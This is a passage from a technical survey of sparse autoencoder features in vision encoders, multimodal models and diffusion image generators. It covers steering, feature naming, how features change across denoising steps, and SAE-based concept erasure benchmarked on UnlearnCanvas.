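Activations from one network helped to rebuild those of the others, though less well than the others' own activations did. More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three networks. Features can fire equally often on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature that fired in one network fired at the same place in the other two. The average was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the label-trained network and 34% for SigLIP, and it exceeded 50% for roughly the hundred most important features. The shared concepts included colours, curves, dog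 faces and bolts.

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, because a feature's importance correlated with its number of joint firings (0.63 overall). Part of this correlation comes from measuring importance by average strength, since a feature that fires often will tend to have both a higher average and more joint firings.

They also found that only 23% to 38% of the universal features had a counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) in an SAE trained on one network alone. They take this as a sign that joint training finds new concepts. But two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds can also disagree substantially, and they compared against random vectors, so retraining alone might explain much of the difference.

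Some features fired in only one network. In DINOv2, these included features for converging perspective lines and tilted views. In SigLIP, some fired both on pictures of a thing and on its written name in the image. The DINOv2 features may not be unique to that network. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, later found features that seem to track depth and perspective in a variant of SigLIP. However, they call the finding anecdotal, and they looked at a middle layer, whereas the universal SAE used the last layer.

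### Inside multimodal language models

In LLaVA, image and text tokens pass through the same language model, which might make their representations more similar. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA 1.5. They asked the model questions such as "What is a clock?" without a picture, then showed it a picture of a clock and asked for a description without naming the object. For nearly all the ImageNet classes they examined, the strongest 1% of features overlapped considerably between the text-only and image prompts.

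The overlap between the picture and text conditions is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems, because Olson and colleagues took the picture condition's features from LLaVA's written answer. A description of a clock is likely to contain the word "clock" or related words, so the overlap may be between two texts about clocks. Taking features only from the image tokens, before the model has written anything, would be a better test. In a second experiment, which did use image tokens, the regions that activated features just after the projection into the language model were still active at its sixth layer, along with some new ones. Visual information therefore persists for at least a few layers. Olson and colleagues describe these results as qualitative and preliminary.

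### Steering LLaVA through one visual feature

Pach and colleagues provide causal evidence linking visual features to words. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on patch tokens from layer 22 of LLaVA's image encoder and set one feature at a time to a chosen value in every image token.

In one example, LLaVA was given a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. The unsteered poem mentioned the colour white. As a "pencil" feature was raised, the poem took on attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. Setting features to negative values had the opposite effect. Without steering, LLaVA correctly described a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. As the "knife" feature was lowered, it first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries and the board. When a "laptop" feature was lowered, LLaVA first called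 the laptop a computer monitor and then left it out.

For a broader test, they asked LLaVA to say in exactly one word what the image showed. They set each of the first 1,000 features in turn to 100 and used CLIP to compare the answer with the 16 images that most activated that feature:

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random ImageNet image and class name | 0.185 |
| White image, no steering | 0.212 |
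| White image, steered | 0.259 |
| ImageNet image and its correct class name | 0.283 |

Steering closed about two-thirds of the gap between the unsteered answer's score and that of a correct class name. On 1,000 real photographs, with only ten features, the score rose by a similar amount, from 0.211 to 0.263. Setting a feature to 100 in every token may well push activations out of distribution, but disruption alone would not produce words that fit the chosen feature. The averages don't show how many features worked, and CLIP was used both to obtain the features and to score the answers.

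The experiment shows that the language model can map a single visual direction to a concept, which makes possible a new way of naming features. It doesn't show that "pencil" is a shared feature in the strict sense, because the SAE processed only image tokens and LLaVA's language model had already been trained to turn such tokens into words.

### How features get names

Zaigrajew and colleagues named each feature with the word whose CLIP vector is nearest to it. This method takes the least compute, but the modality gap can produce wrong names. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier for blonde hair on CLIP's vectors and looked up the names of the features that contributed most. With an ordinary SAE, the list included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With their group-sparse SAE, it included names like "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which also suggested that the classifier relied partly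 on gender. This is a single example, but it shows how a misnamed feature could mislead someone auditing a model.

In a second approach, researchers show a multimodal language model the images that most activate a feature and ask it what the images have in common. They can hide the patches where the feature is inactive or mark the active ones with a heatmap.

Ferrando and colleagues' method needs no example images. They feed a white image to the encoder of a multimodal language model, add the feature's direction to every image token at one layer, and prompt the model to describe the image. They also tried a hybrid that combines this steering with the feature's top five images. They tested all three methods on SAEs with 8,192 features for the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3.

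An image generator drew pictures from a feature's name, and the name's score was the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). A segmentation model also marked the named thing in images that strongly activated the feature, and a second score was the overlap (IoU) between the marked area and the patches where the feature fired.

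| Naming method | Gemma 3 AUROC | Gemma 3 IoU | InternVL3 AUROC | InternVL3 IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.211 | 0.655 | 0.220 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.723 | 0.211 | 0.768 | 0.224 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.198 | 0.775 | 0.201 |
| Hybrid, inactive patches hidden | 0.788 | 0.216 | 0.823 | 0.228 |
| Hybrid with heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.203 |

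Names from steering alone were less accurate than names from top images by AUROC and about as good by overlap, which was low for every method. The hybrid was best overall. Names from steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and names tended to be better when steering and top images independently led to similar ones. Ferrando and colleagues did not test matching to a word list, so its accuracy relative to the other methods is unknown.

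Top images can mislead when a feature's typical surroundings draw attention away from the region where it fires. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which steering and top images differed most in overlap. For 125 of those from InternVL3, heatmaps led the model to name an animal where steering had pointed to the background. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this to 19, so much of the problem comes from how the images are presented. The hybrid with heatmaps still made the mistake 117 times. Some of these may not be plain mistakes, since an "Elsewhere" feature fires on the background only because an animal is present. The label "animal" then describes why the feature fires, but the overlap score rewards only labels that describe where it fires, such as "background".

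Ferrando and colleagues took the best of the three names for each of Gemma 3's 7,690 live features and kept only the roughly 5,000 features whose best name met modest minimum scores.

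## Features in diffusion models and how they change during generation

A classifier processes a picture once, so each layer computes one set of activations. A diffusion model runs each layer at every timestep, often 50 times per picture, as the input changes from pure noise to an almost finished image. A dictionary for one of these layers has to describe activations whose averages, ranges and contents shift during generation.

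Suppose the prompt is "a horse in a field". At step 5 the picture still looks like noise, and the main thing being determined is where a large animal will stand. At step 45 the horse is complete except for details such as the texture of its coat. A feature active on the horse at both steps could be "the same" in three senses: the same dictionary entry, the same direction, or the same effect on the picture when someone changes its strength. A feature can keep its entry and direction while its effect changes from placing an animal at step 5 to only altering its fur at step 45.

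Researchers have built dictionaries in four ways, and each settles part of this question in advance. Write $x_t$ for the activation at step $t$ and one grid position:

| Dictionary | Approximation | Fixed across steps |
|---|---|---|
| One per step | $x_t\approx b_t+\sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_{t,i}$ | nothing |
| One for all steps | $x_t\approx b+\sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_i$ | entry and direction |
| One for all steps, with the timestep as an extra input | the same sum, with $z_t=f(x_t,t)$ | entry and direction |
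| One for whole trajectories | $(x_0,\dots,x_{T-1})\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,(d_{i,0},\dots,d_{i,T-1})$ | entry and strength |

None of them fixes the effect on the picture, which researchers have to test by steering.

### A separate dictionary for each step

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram trained a TopK SAE with $K=32$ for each combination of layer and timestep they studied. They passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and averaged each layer's activations across spatial positions, so their features describe whole images rather than particular locations. On photographs of pets, features from the U-Net's narrowest layer, the *bottleneck*, responded to arrangements such as animals on a blanket or dogs in profile. Features from a later block responded to single breeds, and features from the next block responded to textures such as grass. These examples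 come from timestep 25 on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, so they show how the model represents an almost clean picture.

Kim and colleagues' main measure of specificity is hard to interpret. It is the standard deviation of the class numbers of a feature's top ten images, but class numbers are arbitrary, so a feature for breeds 1 and 37 would score far worse than one for breeds 1 and 2. With 37 breeds, ten random images would score about 10, close to the bottleneck features' score of 9.5. The small classifiers they trained directly on the activations provide better support, because these recognised breeds best from the same block whose features had looked breed-specific.

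Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, focused on how features change during generation. They trained 18 SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one for each combination of three blocks, three steps (the first, middle and last of 50) and two passes (conditional and unconditional). Each SAE decomposes a block's *update*, the difference between its output and its input.

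The researchers named the features by generating images from 40,000 prompts and having a segmentation system mark the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if its active area overlapped the object with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. The researchers could then predict where a horse would end up in the image by measuring how close the names of the features active at each grid position were to the word "horse".

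At the first step, when the model's estimate of the final image shows nothing recognisable, these predictions matched the finished objects with an average IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by the middle step. Features became more specific at later steps. At the last step, the predicted area for a church left out its doors and windows, probably because they had their own features.

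An IoU of 0.26 is modest, since marking the entire picture would score as much for an object that fills 26% of it. The example images are more persuasive because the predicted areas follow the rough positions of several objects at once. Changing the early features gives better evidence that they matter for layout.

### What steering changes early, midway and late

Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture. For the set $C$ of features named after the object, they changed the bottleneck's update $\Delta$ at each position to

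$$\Delta'=\begin{cases}\Delta+\beta\sum_{c\in C}d_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter},\\[2pt] \Delta-\sum_{c\in C}d_c & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

They scaled $\beta$ at each position to the overall strength of the features there. To change the style, they added the direction of a single feature everywhere, such as one whose top images were cartoons. They made each change in only one part of the 50 steps:

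| Steps changed | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% | The object appeared in the chosen quarter | The composition changed but the style did not |
| Next 40% | The layout stayed the same, with distortions | The style changed and the layout stayed the same |
| Last 20% | Only small details changed | Only fine textures changed |

In one image, strengthening the "book" feature midway through generation in the corner with a teacup turned the teacup into a book, while the large book elsewhere did not move. Objects' positions were fixed by that stage, although their identities could still change.

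Changes made early in generation needed a large $\beta$. Tinaz and colleagues suggest this is because information bypasses the edited block through the U-Net's *skip connections*, which link its shrinking half directly to its enlarging half, and through the unconditional pass, which they did not edit.

The evidence that layout forms early is stronger than the evidence that style cannot be set early. The cartoon feature came from the middle step's dictionary, and the researchers chose its counterpart in the first step's dictionary by looking for the feature with the most similar name. The names are averages of words for objects, which describe a style poorly, so the early "cartoon" feature may have been the wrong one. Whenever steps have separate dictionaries, a feature may appear to behave differently at two steps because of the model or because of a bad match.

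### One dictionary reused at every step

The simplest way to avoid matching is to pool activations from all steps into one training set, as Cywiński and Deja did in SAeUron. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary trained on a single step can be useful at other steps. They studied SDXL Turbo, a version of the image generator SDXL trained to need only one to four steps.

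SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 cross-attention blocks. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn and kept the four that affected the images most. For each of the four, they trained a TopK SAE with 5,120 features on what the block adds to its input, using one-step images from 1.5 million prompts. Each image provided a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for a total of 384 million per block.

| Block | Apparent role | Examples of features | Variance explained ($K=10$) | Similarity of top images |
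|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | a cartoon sloth's face, people in the background | 74% | 0.76 |
| mid.0 | unclear | the left part of animal faces, the image border | 59% | 0.70 |
| up.0.0 | local details | collars, buttons on a suit | 64% | 0.74 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style | shadows, animal hair | 67% | 0.73 |

The last column is the average CLIP similarity between images that strongly activate a feature. Single units in the same blocks scored 0.65 to 0.67, random images 0.57, and images from one prompt 0.89.

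Steering supports the division of roles. To turn a feature on or off, Surkov and colleagues add a multiple of its direction to the update at chosen grid positions. When they turned on one composition feature with an empty prompt and every other feature in the block off, the result often showed the thing the feature's description named. Style features in the same test produced pictures like sheets of texture. Weakening a style feature changed the area where it was active 4.7 times as much as the rest of the picture, compared with 1.3 times for composition features. (These ratios assume that a table caption in the paper has its two areas swapped, since it contradicts the text.)

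For a broader test, the researchers built RIEBench, a benchmark of 296 image edits in nine categories. Each edit starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". The model generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation system marks the animal in each. The researchers then regenerate the bunny image, adding features that were stronger on the pig and subtracting features that were stronger on the bunny. A good edit brings the image closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, without changing more of the original picture than necessary.

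In every category except deleting an object, SAE features gave a better trade-off than both single units and a simpler method that transfers the whole difference in activations. Deleted objects often reappeared somewhere else. The simpler method also did well, which means that much of this editing is possible without a dictionary. Using an SAE also makes it possible to choose which parts of the difference to transfer.

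The benchmark mostly selected features from up.0.1 for colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. It rarely selected features from down.2.1, although steering those by hand had dramatic effects. This is probably because the benchmark uses pairs of images that share their noise and most of their prompt, and such images usually have similar compositions.

### Transfer to more steps and other models

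Without further training, the SAEs explained most of the variance in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original SDXL run for 20 steps, and their features could steer generation in both. In SDXL, steering that began later preserved more of the original picture, and style features began to take effect at later steps than composition features. This matches the order that Tinaz and colleagues found in a different model.

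SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which caused a problem. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to both the conditional and the unconditional pass had no visible effect, even at double strength. The guidance formula explains why. Suppose the feature shifts the noise prediction of either pass by $\delta$, and the guidance scale is 7.5:

- Adding it to both passes shifts the guided prediction by $\delta$.
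- Adding it to the conditional pass alone shifts the prediction by $7.5\,\delta$.
- Adding it to the conditional pass and subtracting it from the unconditional one shifts the prediction by $7.5\,\delta+6.5\,\delta=14\,\delta$.

Surkov and colleagues found that the third option worked best.

FLUX, a family of diffusion transformers, needed a separate dictionary, so the researchers trained one with 12,288 features on layer 18 of the fast version, FLUX-schnell, in one-step mode. Its features could steer that model over four steps and the slower FLUX-dev over 25, but the researchers had to add each feature's direction at every layer from 18 onwards to get good results. The evidence for this steering consists of example images.

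Surkov and colleagues also found that the features active at one step closely resembled those active at the next. This is limited evidence that the same features stay active throughout generation, because small changes can add up. If the cosine similarity between consecutive steps were 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees, the active features could have nothing in common with the initial ones after five steps.

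### Telling the SAE the time

An activation's average and scale change from step to step, and a pooled SAE may spend features on describing these changes. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, correct for them before encoding. Their SAE rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activation by amounts that depend on the timestep:

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\odot\big(1+s(t)\big)+m(t).$$

If the horse's activation were (2, 1) at step 5 and (4, 2) at step 45, a scale of 0 would leave the first unchanged and a scale of −½ would halve the second. Both would then be (2, 1), and the encoder would give them the same features. Diffusion transformers already adjust their activations by timestep in this way, so training starts from the model's own values of $s$ and $m$.

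Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on all 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. They also tried training on a random sixteenth of each image's tokens, to make the data less repetitive. On held-out images, the results were:

| Training | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain SAE, sampled tokens | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| With timestep | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
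| With timestep, sampled tokens | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Giving the SAEs the timestep reduced the squared error by 17% to 19%. Sampling tokens improved the cosine similarity more, and with sampling in place, the timestep added only 0.002. The preprint's abstract gives an error of 0.001, which is about ten times lower than these figures and reflects the order of magnitude on training data. The good reconstruction also seems to depend on allowing many active features. The SAEs had a sparsity of 5% with up to 73,728 features. If 5% is the share of features active at once, each token used up to about 3,700, compared with 10 to 160 in the SDXL Turbo dictionaries.

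Huang and colleagues illustrate features ranging from "near", "far" and "shadow" to eagles and their beaks. The active features changed most abruptly at the step when outlines appeared in the image, which fits the idea that the model forms coarse structure before detail. For editing, they concede that older specialised methods still produce better images, and they describe the generation quality as "reasonable" in the published version.

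### Features that last for the whole generation

A dictionary of trajectories treats all the activations at one grid position, from noise to image, as a single long vector. Each feature has one strength for the entire run and a direction for every step. This is a problem because most of an activation is left over from earlier steps. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded activations at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of 50 steps. A linear prediction from the previous recording explained 67% of the variance in the later ones, and copying the previous recording explained 57%.

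They therefore remove the predictable part. For each recording after the first, they fit a linear map $W_t$ and an offset $c_t$ at each grid position, and keep only the *residual*, which the previous activation does not predict:

$$r_t=x_t-(W_t\,x_{t-1}+c_t).$$

The SAE, which they call ReSAE, is trained on the vector $(x_0,r_1,\dots,r_5)$.

Suppose that the evidence for a horse appears at the third recording, and that 90% of it normally carries over from each recording to the next. Along the horse direction, the activations are (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73), while the residuals are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A feature trained on the raw activations has to cover four recordings. A feature trained on the residuals has to cover only the moment when the horse appears, and the linear maps can rebuild the rest of its course:

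$$\phi_0=v_0,\qquad \phi_t=W_t\,\phi_{t-1}+u_t,$$

where $v_0,u_1,\dots,u_5$ are the parts of the feature's learned direction. The horse at step 45 is then the same feature as the horse at step 15, even though its direction in the network has changed.

64% of ReSAE's features concentrated at least three-fifths of their effect on one transition between recordings, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on raw trajectories. This measure favours ReSAE because it uses the same linear maps as ReSAE, but ReSAE still scored higher, 59% to 37%, on a measure based on simple differences between recordings.

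Yeung and colleagues then tested whether the features could be used to tell when something entered a picture. For each of 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, they switched from one prompt to the other at one of four known steps, turning a cat into a tiger, for example. A simple classifier was used to identify the step from the change in feature strengths. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | ReSAE | Raw trajectories | One SAE per step, on residuals | One SAE for all steps |
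|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch located, all features | 45% | 31% | 63% | 35% |
| Switch located, five features | 40% | 33% | 42% | 32% |
| Variance of activations explained | 47% | 58% | 44% | 53% |
| Variance of residuals explained | 31% | 18% | 33% | 20% |

The table covers three of the four approaches, omitting SAEs that receive the timestep as an input. It is still the most direct comparison, since all the SAEs decomposed the same layer with about the same number of active features. Separate SAEs found the switch most often because each of their features belongs to one step, so the active features alone identify the step. But they don't link features at one step to features at the next. ReSAE does, and it locates changes better than the other dictionaries that span all steps, though it reconstructs the activations somewhat less accurately.

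Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on DiT, a diffusion transformer that generates images of a given ImageNet class, by switching the class at one of three steps. With the five most informative features, ReSAE identified the step 62% of the time, compared with 54% for an SAE modelled on TIDE. But late switches change an image less than early ones, so the size of the change is a clue to the step. When they removed that clue, the two methods did equally well with five features.

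ReSAE's encoder needs the complete trajectory, so nobody can compute a feature's strength until generation finishes. The linear maps also cover only one layer, six of the 50 steps and one denoising schedule.

### One dictionary across blocks as well

The horse also passes through several blocks within each step. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for all 50 steps of SDXL and for the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues had decomposed separately. After rescaling the updates to a common size, they adjust each block $b$ with a small linear correction $U_bV_b$ of rank 16. The encoder then adds offsets that depend on the timestep and the block:

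$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x+U_bV_b\,x-\beta)+b_{\text{enc}}+\phi(t)+\phi'(b,t)\big)\Big).$$

The decoder is the same everywhere. The training loss keeps the correction $\phi'$ small and pulls the blocks' average feature strengths towards one another.

With $K=20$, this dictionary left 40% of the variance unexplained, and Lei and Yao report 49% for separate SAEs on SDXL Turbo. This difference doesn't show that sharing improves reconstruction, because the two figures describe different models with different numbers of steps. Surkov and colleagues also reported only about 27% unexplained for their own SAEs, at $K=20$ and with half as many features. Sharing more clearly reduces size, with 28 million parameters compared with 105 million for four separate SAEs of the same width.

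The shared dictionary lets researchers follow the horse through the network. The features that best represented a horse in down.2.1 were strongest early and then faded, while those in up.0.1 grew stronger and overtook them partway through generation. Trains, benches and aeroplanes showed the same pattern. Lei and Yao also compared each concept's five strongest features with those at the first step. In down.2.1, the average overlap fell from 0.75 to 0.49 during generation, so the dictionary features representing a concept had partly changed by the end.

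Some of this turnover may come from the SAE. The offset $\phi(t)$ changes each feature's strength according to the timestep alone, so a feature could fade even if the activation stayed the same. Comparing the blocks' relative shares of a concept's activity reduces this problem, because the blocks have most of the offset in common. Activity still moved from down.2.1 towards mid.0 and up.0.1 by this measure.

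A shared feature can also have a broad meaning. Feature 6223 was among the ten most relevant in mid.0 for horses, cats and dogs, and was active along each animal's body. It seems to represent four-legged animals in general, so weakening it to remove a horse would probably affect cats and dogs too.

### Whether an interpretable feature controls the output

A feature can be active wherever there is red cloth without making cloth red when added. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test what a feature does when added separately from where it is active. They trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step, covering five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations.

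Each feature is represented by an average of the SigLIP 2 vectors of the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image, with stronger activations given more weight. Since SigLIP 2 places images and text in one space, a user can type "red dress" and retrieve the feature whose average is closest. This tends to find features for dresses, because the object dominates the phrase. To find the feature for red, the user can search with the difference between "red dress" and "dress" instead. Suppose "dress" is (1, 0) and "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6). In the direct search, a dress feature at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a red feature at (0, 1) scores 0.6. With the difference, (−0.2, 0.6), the dress feature scores −0.2 and the red feature scores 0.6.

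The causal test repeats the generation with the same prompt and noise and adds the feature's direction only on the dress:

$$x'_{t,p}=x_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat d .$$

Here $M_p$ is 1 for tokens on the dress and 0 elsewhere, $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $R(t)$ is the typical size of an activation at that step, and $\rho$ is the strength. The researchers measured how much closer the dress came to the description and how much the rest of the picture changed. They tested 100 target concepts, each in ten contexts. Some prompts left the property open, and others specified a conflicting one.

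Searching with the difference produced larger average gains on the target than the direct search, but it didn't consistently preserve the surroundings better. At best, a single feature achieved 86% of the gain from a reference method that had access to the activations of an image with the desired property. In one example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 produced no further gain and almost doubled the change outside the dress.

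Xu and colleagues picked the best strength for each case after seeing the outcomes, and they used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the images. Both choices make the results look better. The study also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately while using few of its features, which leaves few to search. It reveals little about how features change across timesteps because the dictionaries come from one-step models, though the researchers also reused some of them to steer a slower, many-step model.

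He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, start from the concept and look for features that match it. Their SAE adds a learned vector for the timestep to each activation before encoding. They then freeze it and train a linear map, $\Delta h=W_\Delta z+b_\Delta$, from feature strengths to a change in the activation that makes CLIP rate a face as, say, smiling. The features with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ become the concept's features. To check them, the researchers apply the map to those features alone and compare the effect on the intended attribute with the average effect on others:

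$$\text{EPR}=\frac{\text{average change in the target attribute}}{\text{average change in the other attributes}} .$$

| Attribute | CASL | Best of five other editing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Beards | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 |

CASL came first for all four attributes, but its lead is large only for smiling, and the scores vary widely between images. A ratio of 1 means that the intended attribute changed no more than the average unrelated one, so the edit for big noses was barely specific. $W_\Delta$, rather than the SAE's own directions, determines how the activation changes. The experiment therefore shows that the selected features carry information about smiling, but not that steering along their own directions would make a face smile.

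## Erasing a concept from an image generator

A company that runs an image generator may want it to stop producing violent scenes, or pictures in the style of an artist who objects. Training a new model on cleaned data would achieve this but is expensive. *Concept erasure* methods try to get the same result with the existing model. Researchers also call this unlearning, although that term has two meanings.

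Many methods erase a concept by changing the generator's weights. SalUn, the strongest of these in the tests below, identifies the weights that matter most for the concept and fine-tunes those. An SAE method leaves the weights unchanged. It inserts an SAE between two blocks of the U-Net and alters the concept's features each time the model runs. This only keeps the concept from appearing in the images, so the generator still contains what it learned about the concept.

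Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, present this as an advantage, because detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. That is useful to a company that keeps the model on its own servers. But anyone who holds the weights can leave the SAE out, so the method gives little protection once a model is public. Changing the weights is harder to undo, but it doesn't guarantee removal either. Cywiński and Deja argue that fine-tuning often only masks a concept.

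Blocking also requires little storage or extra computation. The SAE in SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's method, takes up 0.2 GB, covers many concepts at once and slows generation by less than 3%. SalUn, by contrast, needs a separate 4 GB model for each concept.

The case for erasure with an SAE rests on four premises:

1. The dictionary contains features for the concept.
2. A procedure can find them.
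3. Suppressing them removes the concept from the picture.
4. Everything else survives.

### How SAeUron selects and suppresses features

To find the features for horses, Cywiński and Deja collect activations from images with and without horses. For feature $i$ at timestep $t$, let $\mu_i^{+}$ be its average strength on the horse images and $\mu_i^{-}$ its average on the others. The score is

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{+}}-\frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{-}} .$$

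Each fraction is the feature's share of the total strength, so a feature scores highly only if its share is larger when a horse is present. Here is an invented case with three features:

| Feature | Average with horses | Share | Average without | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 2 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| fur | 3 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| grass | 5 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

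Grass is the strongest feature in the horse pictures but gets the lowest score. SAeUron computes the scores separately for each timestep. It drops features that almost never or almost always fire, and keeps the few highest-scoring features out of 20,480.

During generation, it looks at each grid position and checks whether a selected feature exceeds its average over all the validation images. If so, it replaces the feature's strength $z_i$ with

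$$z_i'=\gamma\,\mu_i^{+}\,z_i ,$$

where the multiplier $\gamma$ is negative. The January 2025 preprint uses −1 for every style but tunes $\gamma$ for each object, with values from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats. For horses it is −20. If the horse feature has a strength of 3 at some position, the new strength is −20 × 2 × 3 = −120. Setting the feature to zero would have moved the activation by 3 along the feature's direction, whereas this rule moves it by 123.

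Weaker settings often leave the object visible. One likely reason is that other features at the same position, such as fur, still suggest an animal. The prompt also reaches the U-Net through other blocks, which the SAE doesn't modify.

### What UnlearnCanvas measures

Most of these studies use the same benchmark, UnlearnCanvas. It combines 20 objects with 50 styles and comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw them all. Prompts follow the pattern "An image of {object} in {style} style", and two image classifiers, one for objects and one for styles, judge the results. When the task is to erase horses, there are three accuracies:

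- *Unlearning accuracy* is the share of images from horse prompts that the object classifier does not label as horses.
- *In-domain retain accuracy* is how often that classifier recognises the other objects when the prompt asks for them.
- *Cross-domain retain accuracy* is how often the style classifier recognises the requested style.

Studies usually report the mean of the three scores. An unmodified generator would average about 67%, because it scores zero on the first and almost 100% on the other two.

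In the January 2025 preprint, SAeUron, the SAE method, averaged 97.85% for styles and 83.69% for objects, while SalUn averaged 90.6% and 94.28%. Styles may be easier for SAeUron because a style looks much the same throughout a picture, and a single feature per timestep was enough to remove one. An object has parts, many of them shared with other objects.

The published version of the paper gives accuracies averaging 90.0% for objects, but a rerun for *SAEmnesia* with the public code and weights gave 82.3%. The rerun removed objects more often but preserved less, as expected with stronger suppression. Its multipliers averaged about −21, compared with −12 in the preprint.

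### Whether a concept has features of its own

Cywiński and Deja tested their feature selection by training a simple classifier to recognise the 20 objects from two selected features per object. They used activations from the unconditional pass so that the prompt could not directly reveal the object. The classifier was highly accurate at most timesteps. Heatmaps showed the selected features firing on the object and not around it, with separate features for a dog's ears and paws.

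In the same experiment, randomly chosen features were less accurate, but still far better than guessing. Information about the object is therefore spread over much of the dictionary, so suppressing two features leaves most of that information in place.

The dictionary's training prompts also covered exactly the objects and styles used in the benchmark, which made them easier to erase. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, unlearning accuracy was 99.8% for those styles and 51.0% for the rest. A general-purpose generator can depict far more than 70 concepts, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept may be closer to the lower figure.

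Two later methods use labels during training to give concepts cleaner features. *SAEmnesia* deals with a concept that the dictionary has split over many features. It begins with an ordinary trained SAE and assigns each concept the feature with the highest score. It then continues training with an extra loss for every concept present in the image,

$$-\log\sigma(v),\qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

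where $v$ is the assigned feature's value before the TopK selection. At $v=0$ the loss is 0.69 and at $v=3$ it is 0.05, so training pushes the feature to respond strongly whenever its concept is present. Another term discourages features for objects from rising and falling together with features for styles.

For flowers, the highest score of any feature rose from 0.017 to 0.040. Suppression then needs one feature per concept and a gentler multiplier, averaging −6.6. It also takes less tuning, because SAEmnesia only has to try 7 possible multipliers for each concept, while an ordinary SAE has 210 settings to try because the number of features to suppress, up to 30, must also be chosen.

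The extra loss rewards a feature for firing when its concept is present but doesn't directly penalise it for firing at other times. The labels come from the prompt and apply to every grid position, so a patch of sky in a picture of a horse also counts as "horse". The method also doesn't separate similar objects. Cats and dogs had the same most active feature at ten timesteps, the same number as with SAeUron. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge this interference and doubt that one feature per concept would still work with 20,000 concepts.

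Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, start from the opposite problem, features that several concepts share. Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features but trains the SAE so that different concepts produce different patterns of feature strengths. It works as follows:

1. For each training image and timestep, average the feature strengths over all grid positions. Positions count for more if the U-Net's cross-attention links them to the concept's words, so the sky contributes little to "horse".
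2. Scale the result to length 1, which gives a summary vector $u_i$.
3. Add a *contrastive loss*, which pulls together summaries with the same concept label and pushes the others apart.

For one image $i$ and a partner $j$ with the same label, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)},$$

with $\tau=0.07$. Suppose a batch holds two horse images whose summaries have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and one dog image with a similarity of 0.8 to the first. The loss for the first image is 0.21. If training lowers the dog's similarity to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.003.

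SAEParate also adds a layer to the encoder, because a single linear step can do little to separate overlapping concepts. In a smaller experiment, the contrastive loss alone raised unlearning accuracy for objects from 58% to 84%, and the two changes together raised it to 96%. The extra layer alone lowered it to 48%. Reconstruction became somewhat worse, with unexplained variance rising from 17% to 22%.

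These are the main results for erasing objects:

| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Style kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
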